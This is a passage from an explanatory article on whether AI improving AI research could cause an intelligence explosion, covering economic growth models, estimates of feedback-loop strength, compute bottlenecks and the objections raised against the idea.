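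A permanent limit on compute might also change what researchers look for. Companies that expect much larger computers every year have good reason to look for methods that suit larger computers, and little reason to look for ways to get more out of the same computer. Cunningham and colleagues point out that such a limit would reverse those incentives. A determined effort could then find more improvements than past progress at small scale suggests.

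A public contest gives some idea of what such an effort can achieve. Participants try to train a small language model, NanoGPT, to a set loss as fast as possible on eight GPUs. The record fell from 45 minutes in mid-2024 to about three minutes a year later. That improvement is much faster than any rate in the table, but the starting code left a lot of room for improvement, and some of the speedup came from using the chips better without reducing the number of operations.

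Cunningham and colleagues report that METR asked contributors what their improvements had cost and estimated about $2,500 of human labour for each 1 per cent speedup. If that price stayed constant, doubling the speed would cost about $174,000. AI agents found their first improvements more cheaply, but made little further progress after a few thousand dollars per run. Progress on fixed hardware is therefore possible, but in this test it still depended on people once the easy improvements were gone.

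### AlphaGo Zero

Yudkowsky's favourite example of fast improvement is AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in 2017. In MIRI's reply to Chollet, he argues that Go players had built up their knowledge over many generations and that no individual could have rediscovered it, yet the program surpassed it in three days. It started by playing random moves and used no human games. After each game against itself, it adjusted its neural network to better predict the winner and the moves its search had selected. The improved network made the next search stronger. After three days, it won 100 games out of 100 against the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol.

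DeepMind could train AlphaGo Zero in three days because it used a great deal of hardware at once. The program played 4.9 million games in that time and took about 0.4 seconds over each move. If a game lasts 200 moves, that is more than 12 years of play on one machine with four of Google's specialised AI chips. At the $6.50 an hour that Google charged to rent each chip in 2018, the games would have cost nearly $3 million, which was cheap for a superhuman player.

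The example does show that a system can far exceed what people have collectively learned, and that the best human performance can be well below what is possible. AlphaGo Zero later reached an Elo rating of 5,135, according to Thompson and colleagues, while the strongest human had about 3,800. But its success depended on a perfect simulator and an exact score.

Parts of AI research come surprisingly close to AlphaGo Zero's conditions. Chen and colleagues' agents could test a training method in half an hour on one GPU and receive a score automatically. At that rate, 4.9 million trials would take 280 years on a single GPU, but about a day on 100,000 of them. The harder problem is that a small experiment may not predict the result of a large one. AlphaGo Zero didn't have this problem because what it learned only had to work on the same size of board, not on one a million times larger. A researcher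 who compared LSTMs and transformers only in tiny models would have seen that transformers were a useful improvement, but not that they were the most important one of the decade. Some methods may even look worse than the alternatives at small scale and better at large scale.

### Inputs to algorithmic research

Algorithms improved while the resources used to improve them grew very quickly. Total staff at the leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, and the world's stock of AI computing power has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, according to estimates collected by Cunningham and colleagues. Much of that computing power goes into research. In 2024, about 10 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute went to the final training runs of released models, and the rest went to experiments and other training. Estimates for Chinese companies are similar.

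If research inputs and algorithmic efficiency both triple every year, each doubling of efficiency comes with a doubling of inputs. In the chip industry, each doubling of transistor density needed only about 14 per cent more researchers. The comparison may be unfair to AI, since AI companies' staff figures include salespeople and lawyers, and the companies buy some of their chips to serve customers rather than to do research.

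As in other sciences, it is also unclear whether steady progress required this growth in inputs or whether much of the extra effort was duplication. A long period of constant inputs would help settle this, but modern AI has never had one.

Spending on compute for language models jumped around 2018 and 2019, but Ho and colleagues found no clear sign that algorithms improved much faster afterwards. This could be a small clue that extra resources do little to speed up discovery, although their test could have detected only a large change.

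In MIRI's reply, Yudkowsky guessed that making AI researchers think a thousand times faster might speed up progress 50-fold, and that giving them computers a thousand times faster would speed it up fivefold at most. He offered no data for either number. Economists still disagree about how far labour can replace the computing power used in experiments.

### Cheaper models that follow the leaders

Companies with far smaller budgets often release models that match the best ones from several months earlier. The Chinese company DeepSeek said the final training run of its V3 model, released in December 2024, cost about $5.6 million. Many people took this as proof that building capable models no longer required enormous resources.

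Some of the saving comes from real progress in algorithms. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a model that arrives six months later needs 1.7 times less compute to reach the same level. If efficiency grows tenfold every year, it needs 3.2 times less. If the later model used only a tenth of the compute, the rest of the saving must have come from something else.

Published training costs can leave out part of the total. DeepSeek's report, for example, says that its figure excludes earlier research and experiments. If the final training run uses only 10 per cent of a company's research compute, as at OpenAI in 2024, the full cost could be ten times the published one.

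Followers can also benefit from the leaders' experiments. Suppose a leader uses 90 units of compute to find a method that works and 10 for the final run. A follower that has read the leader's papers, or just knows which approach succeeded, might need 10 units for experiments and the same 10 for the final run. It reaches the same level with a fifth of the compute, but it could not have got there first with that amount.

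Followers can also train their models on a stronger model's answers, a method called distillation. DeepSeek tested this in 2025 with a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen series. The model scored 47 per cent on a mathematics competition after practising on problems by itself through large-scale reinforcement learning, and 73 per cent when it instead learned from worked answers by DeepSeek's much larger R1 model. DeepSeek concluded that distillation was the economical choice for a small model, but that going beyond the existing frontier might still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

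Followers therefore provide good evidence that the cost of reaching a known level falls quickly, but much weaker evidence that anyone could reach a new level cheaply. A company that overtook the leaders with a tenth of their total research budget would be a far better test of the second claim than one that stays a few months behind.

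## Economic models of AI improving AI

Economists combine the two claims by expressing each as a number and multiplying the numbers. The first is how much a gain in AI capability raises research output, and the second is how much further capability the extra research brings. If the product is large enough, progress speeds up without more people or chips. A high value for one can make up for a low value for the other, so the question can't be answered from either claim alone.

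### Toy models of reinvestment

The computer scientist Edward Felten has argued that self-improvement need not lead to an explosion, using almost the same equation as the one behind Yudkowsky's "fizzle". In Felten's equation, intelligence grows at a rate proportional to its own logarithm.

With natural logarithms, a system at 10 gains 2.3 points a year, one at 100 gains 4.6 and one at 1,000 gains 6.9. The system keeps getting better at improving itself, but going from 10 to 100 takes 24 years, from 100 to 1,000 takes about 148, and from 1,000 to 10,000 takes nearly 1,070. In the fizzle scenario, this equation describes the total research done, and capability is the logarithm of that total, so it rises even more slowly.

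The result depends on the choice of a logarithm. Yudkowsky suggests starting instead from the observed curve of progress that people made with constant effort, then working out what would happen if the improving system did the research itself. For example, if capability is the square root of total work, rising from 10 to 11 takes 21 units of work and rising from 100 to 101 takes 201. If the number of units the system does each year equals its capability, either step takes about two years, so its progress is linear. The table applies the same method to other curves.

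| Capability under constant outside effort | Capability once the system does the research |
|---|---|
| Logarithm of time | Still roughly the logarithm of time |
| Square root of time | Proportional to time |
| Proportional to time | Exponential |
| Exponential | Infinite after a finite time |

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) describes an example of the last row that the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. In this example, human engineers double the speed of computers every two years. Once AI researchers running on those computers take over, each doubling makes them twice as fast, so the next doubling takes half as long. The doublings take two years, one year, six months and so on, so infinitely many fit into four years.

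But the number of chip researchers rose 18-fold while the speed of computers kept doubling. Yudkowsky's method needs the curve for constant effort, which is much flatter than the historical one. Economists have an equation that separates effort from difficulty.

### The Jones equation

The economist Charles Jones proposed the equation in 1995 for technology in general. Applied to AI, with A as algorithmic efficiency and L as the number of researchers, it is:

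yearly gain in A = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

The constant δ sets the overall pace. λ is at most 1 and allows for duplicated work. At λ = 0.8, twice as many researchers make progress 1.74 times as fast. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

growth rate of A = δ × L^λ / A^β

If β is 1 and the number of researchers is constant, the growth rate halves whenever efficiency doubles. Steady growth requires L^λ to rise as fast as A^β, so efficiency grows λ/β times as fast as the number of researchers. This ratio is the return to research, r, which is how many times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort during steady growth. By Bloom and colleagues' figures, r was roughly 5 for computer chips and 0.2 for corn seed.

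Now let AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of computing power, C. Twice the efficiency means twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so L becomes C × A:

growth rate of A = δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β)

Growth speeds up if λ is larger than β, which means r is above 1. With λ = 1 and β = 0.5, r is 2. If the first doubling takes a year, the next takes 8.5 months and the one after that 6, and the whole infinite series of doublings takes 3.4 years. With λ = 0.5 and β = 1, r is 0.5, and the doublings take 12, 17 and 24 months. In that case there is no explosion even if machines do all the research, whereas Good wrote that one would "unquestionably" follow.

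Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson analysed this fully automated case in a 2025 report for the research organisation Forethought. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists their estimate of r as 1 to 4, along with other central estimates ranging from 0.83 for computer chess to 1.89 for language models. The published values lie on both sides of the threshold, mostly above it.

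Ord points out that growth in A gives a laboratory more AI researchers but not more intelligent ones. He calls this an efficiency explosion and treats it as something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on raising their intelligence.

### The three-part condition

People still do much of AI research, so the effect of better AI on research depends on how much it helps them. Cunningham and colleagues allow for this with three numbers:

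loop strength = return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to algorithmic efficiency

AI progress accelerates by itself if the loop strength is above 1. The loop strength depends on three elasticities, each of which is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1 per cent and the others stay fixed. The response of research effort to capability reflects how far general ability carries over to AI research. The other two concern resource requirements. The return to research reflects how fast ideas get harder to find, and the response of capability to efficiency measures how much capability a saving in compute brings.

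To estimate the loop strength, Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and research inputs both triple every year, which makes the return to research 1. They measure capability by the ECI. A 1 per cent gain in efficiency adds 0.065 points at their slope of 6.5, so the condition becomes:

1 × response × 6.5 > 1

To reach the threshold, one ECI point therefore has to raise research effort by about 15 per cent. At that value, a 1 per cent gain in efficiency adds 0.065 points, which raises research effort by 1 per cent, just enough to sustain another 1 per cent gain. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would be at the threshold if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research 15 per cent more productive.

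The arbitrary scale of the ECI does not affect the result. If Epoch AI doubled every score, each point would raise research effort half as much, but each efficiency gain would add twice as many points.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual response at 9 per cent per ECI point. They spread the fourfold uplift that Anthropic's researchers reported over the 16 ECI points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when the uplift was not clearly above zero, and Opus 4.8. Multiplying the 9 per cent by 6.5 gives a loop strength of a little under 0.6.

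Feedback could greatly accelerate progress well before the loop reached 1 and became self-sustaining, because each improvement would help produce more. If the loop stayed at 0.56, each unit of outside improvement would eventually bring 2.3 units in total, so steady growth in outside inputs would eventually raise efficiency 2.3 times as fast as it would without feedback. At 0.8, efficiency would eventually rise 5 times as fast.

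### Which inputs change the verdict

The table changes one assumption at a time, except in the fourth row.

| Assumption | Loop strength |
|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues' values | 0.56 |
| Efficiency doubles every year instead of tripling | 0.36 |
| Efficiency grows tenfold a year | 1.18 |
| Efficiency grows tenfold a year, with the slope reduced to 3.7 | 0.67 |
| Research inputs double every year instead of tripling | 0.89 |
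| AI raises researchers' output 1.4 times instead of 4 | 0.14 |
| Researchers' work counts for only a third of research effort | 0.19 |
| The whole fourfold uplift came from the last 8 ECI points | 1.13 |

The loop would stay below the threshold of 1 even with tenfold growth in efficiency, the highest published estimate. Growth that fast would push the loop above 1 if the slope stayed the same, but it would also mean that better algorithms account for more of the past gains in the ECI, which would lower the slope to about 3.7.

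The response of research effort to capability, by contrast, could be far from its average. The 9 per cent figure covers a period that began when AI hardly helped researchers. If the first 8 points added nothing and the last 8 quadrupled researchers' output, each of those last 8 added about 19 per cent, and the loop is already above 1. Cunningham and colleagues expect the response to be rising, noting that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

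The estimate of carry-over could also be much too high. The fourfold uplift is self-reported and covers only people's work, not research as a whole. Correcting only for the share of research costs that goes to researchers' work lowers the loop to 0.19. If all of the uplift also came in the last 8 points, the loop would be 0.38. For the average response over all 16 points to reach the threshold, AI would have to raise total research effort almost twelvefold. Carry-over is therefore the least certain number in the calculation and the most likely to change the answer, and a single average isn't enough to tell whether it has already done so.

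### Labour and computing power

More AI researchers may be of little use if they have to wait for computing power to run their experiments. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. The standard formula for research effort, with K as research compute, L as labour and γ as the weight on compute, is:

effort = (γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

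The formula is undefined at σ = 1, so effort there is given by its limit, K^γ × L^(1−γ). The table shows research effort when compute stays at 1 and the two inputs have equal weight.

| Labour | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 32 | 266 |

At σ = 0.5, the formula is the same as Amdahl's law, and no amount of labour can more than double the effort. If compute had a weight of 0.05 instead, the limit would be 20-fold, so this kind of bottleneck can still allow a large acceleration before it prevents any more.

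Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what this means for fully automated research with fixed computing power. If σ is above 1, an explosion requires r to be above 1, as in the Jones equation. If σ is exactly 1, r must exceed the reciprocal of labour's weight, which is 3 if that weight is a third. If σ is below 1, an explosion is possible only if ideas get easier to find as algorithms improve. But then human researchers alone would eventually produce an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

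They estimated σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and the companies bought far more of it per employee, as one would expect if compute can easily replace labour. The estimated σ is 2.58, which means that a 1 per cent rise in pay relative to the price of compute goes with 2.58 per cent more compute per employee.

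Their alternative calculation counts experiments instead of raw computing power. Experiments near the size of the best models need more compute as those models grow, and their price has risen faster than researchers' pay. With this measure, the same data give a σ of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

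The data are too weak to choose between these results. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company for one year. Whitfill and Wu also had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, a ratio that a news outlet had reported for OpenAI in 2024. That assumption keeps the number of near-frontier experiments constant and probably pushes the second estimate towards zero. They warn that this estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed over time.

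Better researchers might also need fewer large experiments. A laboratory that can predict how its largest models will behave from experiments a thousandth of the size can run a thousand times as many with the same compute. If AI systems kept getting better at such predictions, compute could become less of a bottleneck, although some important methods show their full value only at large scale.

### Efficiency and capability together

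In the Jones equation, enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible because it implies that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. His model therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the output per unit of computing power on those tasks.

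An explosion requires both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI systems can do a vast amount of work on some tasks, but progress is held up by the tasks that people still have to do. If only capability improves, AI can do more kinds of task, but a fixed amount of computing power must be divided among them.

Tadepalli estimates one return for efficiency and another for capability, and an explosion requires both to be above 1. His estimate for efficiency is 1.07, because efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold. His estimate for capability is 3.45. He draws the six inputs at random from ranges based on published estimates, and an explosion follows in 49 per cent of the draws. He says this is not a probability, because he chose the ranges to span the evidence. Efficiency has the lower return in 80 per cent of draws.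 Its growth rate is also the largest source of uncertainty, with estimates from 9 per cent a year to 3.2-fold a year.

The high estimate of the return on capability is more doubtful than its range suggests. Tadepalli derives it from METR's time horizon by assuming that a model can do every research task up to a certain length and none beyond it. In his calibration, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the work that only people could do before. Better software alone would then automate more than two-thirds of the remaining work every year. But Kirgis and colleagues' reviewers rejected papers by agents that could run hundreds of experiments and still failed at judgements that take an expert little time. Length is a poor measure of difficulty for such tasks, so the estimate largely assumes the carry-over from general ability to AI research that it depends on.

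Tadepalli's result is consistent with a current loop strength of 0.56, because a loop that is too weak to cause an explosion now can become strong enough later. Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much today's AI helps today's researchers, while Tadepalli asks what would eventually happen if the trends continued and AI did almost every task. However, his model leaves out computing power for experiments, so the bottleneck that Whitfill and Wu tried to measure could still prevent the explosion.

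### How an acceleration would unfold

Burtsev derives a similar threshold by dividing the research gain that remains after the whole development process by the rate at which research gets harder. More money or staff speeds up AI improvement but also uses up the easy discoveries faster, so in his basic model it does not bring the system closer to the threshold. Fast progress alone therefore does not show that AI is sustaining its own acceleration.

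Two linked laboratories can together cross the threshold for self-sustaining growth even if neither could alone. For example, if each unit of improvement in either laboratory leads to another 0.7 units there and 0.4 in the other, one unit in each leads to 1.1 in each. Published papers, shared software and staff who change employers strengthen such links, so an estimate for a single company may understate the strength of the feedback loop across the whole field.

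The time each round of self-improvement takes limits how fast AI can improve. Burtsev finds that when research is very fast, the main constraint is the wait for a finished successor. Ord shows that capability cannot become infinite in finite time unless the length of rounds shrinks toward zero. If every round takes at least a month, at most twelve fit into a year, so capability stays finite however much each round adds.

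Growth could still be extremely fast. Suppose each round of improvement makes a system 1.2 times as capable. Capability then multiplies by 1.44 each year with six-month rounds, and by 8.9 with one-month rounds. Growth is faster than exponential while the rounds get shorter. Once they can't get shorter, growth becomes exponential again at a much higher rate, and later levels off as improvements run out. Ord considers this sequence quite plausible.

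Rising growth rates are therefore not evidence that capability will become infinite within a finite time. If AI capability grew by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the one after, and the pattern continued, it would still be finite at every date. In equations that set no minimum time for a round of improvement, a very small difference in how the growth rate depends on capability can determine the outcome. Capability stays finite at every date if the growth rate rises with the logarithm of capability, but becomes infinite within a finite time if the growth rate rises with any positive power of it.

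The choice of scale matters less here than elsewhere, because a quantity and its logarithm become infinite at the same moment, even if only one of them is growing faster than exponentially. But some measures can become infinite without the system being capable in general. For example, the average time between a system's mistakes on one kind of task becomes infinite when it stops making them, though it might still be poor at everything else.

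### Revenue and more computing power

In the models so far, computing power is fixed or grows for outside reasons. In reality, more capable AI earns more money, and companies spend some of it on chips and data that make the next models more capable. In a 2026 National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, Davidson, Basil Halperin and colleagues worked out how to combine several such loops, and Cunningham and colleagues apply the method to AI. Roughly, the strengths of the research loop and the economic loops add up, and the total has to be above 1.

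AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, while the best ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year. If capability caused all of that revenue growth, each point added about 8 per cent to revenue. If spending on training compute rose in proportion to revenue, the slope of 6.5 would give the loop in which capability raises revenue and revenue funds more compute a strength of very roughly 0.5. Neither this loop nor the research loop, at 0.56, would sustain an acceleration alone, but their combined strength would be just over 1, which would be enough to sustain one.

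That revenue figure is probably too high. Revenue also grew because customers were still discovering the products and companies hired more salespeople. Investors, rather than customers, have paid for most of the laboratories' spending. The loop is also slow because chip factories and power stations take years to build. Local opposition adds to the delay, and developers cancelled at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

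The link between capability and output has been much weaker for the economy as a whole. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. An AI company can keep growing quickly while it is a small part of the economy, but eventually its spending on chips can rise only as fast as the economy can pay for it.

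### Narrow and broad capability

AI might not need general ability to speed up AI research. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capability, which helps find better algorithms, from broad capability, which is useful in the rest of the economy. Only narrow capability feeds back into AI research. A system that was excellent at optimising training code but poor at law, medicine and management could therefore start an acceleration in algorithmic efficiency.

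How much this would help with other work depends on whether better algorithms keep improving broad capability. They might not if other fields lack data or reliable ways to check answers. AI could then advance very fast in programming, mathematics and other subjects where answers are easy to check, while progress elsewhere stayed slow.

The acceleration might also be short if AI can improve only some of the algorithms. By Amdahl's law, if two processes each use half of a training run's compute, making one of them 100 times as efficient less than doubles overall efficiency. Some components also have little room to improve. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can get at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues call such temporary accelerations growth spurts.

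An "apple-picking" model by Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty gives another reason for a spurt to end. AI can pick all the apples up to a certain height with very few resources, but adding more pickers of the same height then yields little. This fits METR's results on the NanoGPT contest, in which agents soon ran out of improvements. More capable AI could reach higher, so the model doesn't rule out a series of spurts.

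Narrow progress could also become broad. A system optimizing only for a benchmark score might discover a way for models to learn from far fewer examples, which would help in almost every field. Until something like that happens, the ECI may be the wrong measure for the research loop, because it averages over many subjects.

### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad argues that such growth is unlikely to last because good ideas get harder to find, one slow part of the process can hold up the rest, physical limits prevent hardware from improving forever, and large increases in computing power bring much smaller gains in performance. He adds that the singularity hypothesis is a strong claim, so its defenders need strong evidence that growth would continue over many orders of magnitude.

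The models already include most of these obstacles. A positive β represents ideas getting harder to find, which lowers the return to research, but not necessarily below 1. This growing difficulty rules out acceleration if the research workforce is constant, but in these models the workforce grows with every improvement in AI. Thorstad's objection about bottlenecks concerns σ, which the available data barely constrain. Because extra computing power brings only small gains, capability responds less to efficiency, but a large response of research effort can compensate.

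The evidence he asks for is harder to provide. No one has measured the three parts of the loop at the same laboratory in the same year, and all three could change as AI improves. The condition concerns what would happen if computing power and staff stopped growing, but the historical data come from a time when both were growing quickly. Even a reliable measurement of loop strength above 1 would show only that progress was accelerating at the time of the measurement.

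Physical limits and a lack of new ideas will eventually stop any acceleration, so the disagreement is partly about how far AI would get first. Suppose AI does all the research on fixed computing power, and r starts at 2 but falls by 10 per cent with every doubling of efficiency. After seven doublings, r drops below 1, and algorithms are 128 times as efficient as at first. That gain would add about 31 ECI points at a slope of 6.5, or about 18 at the lower slope of 3.7. The gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 is 24 points.
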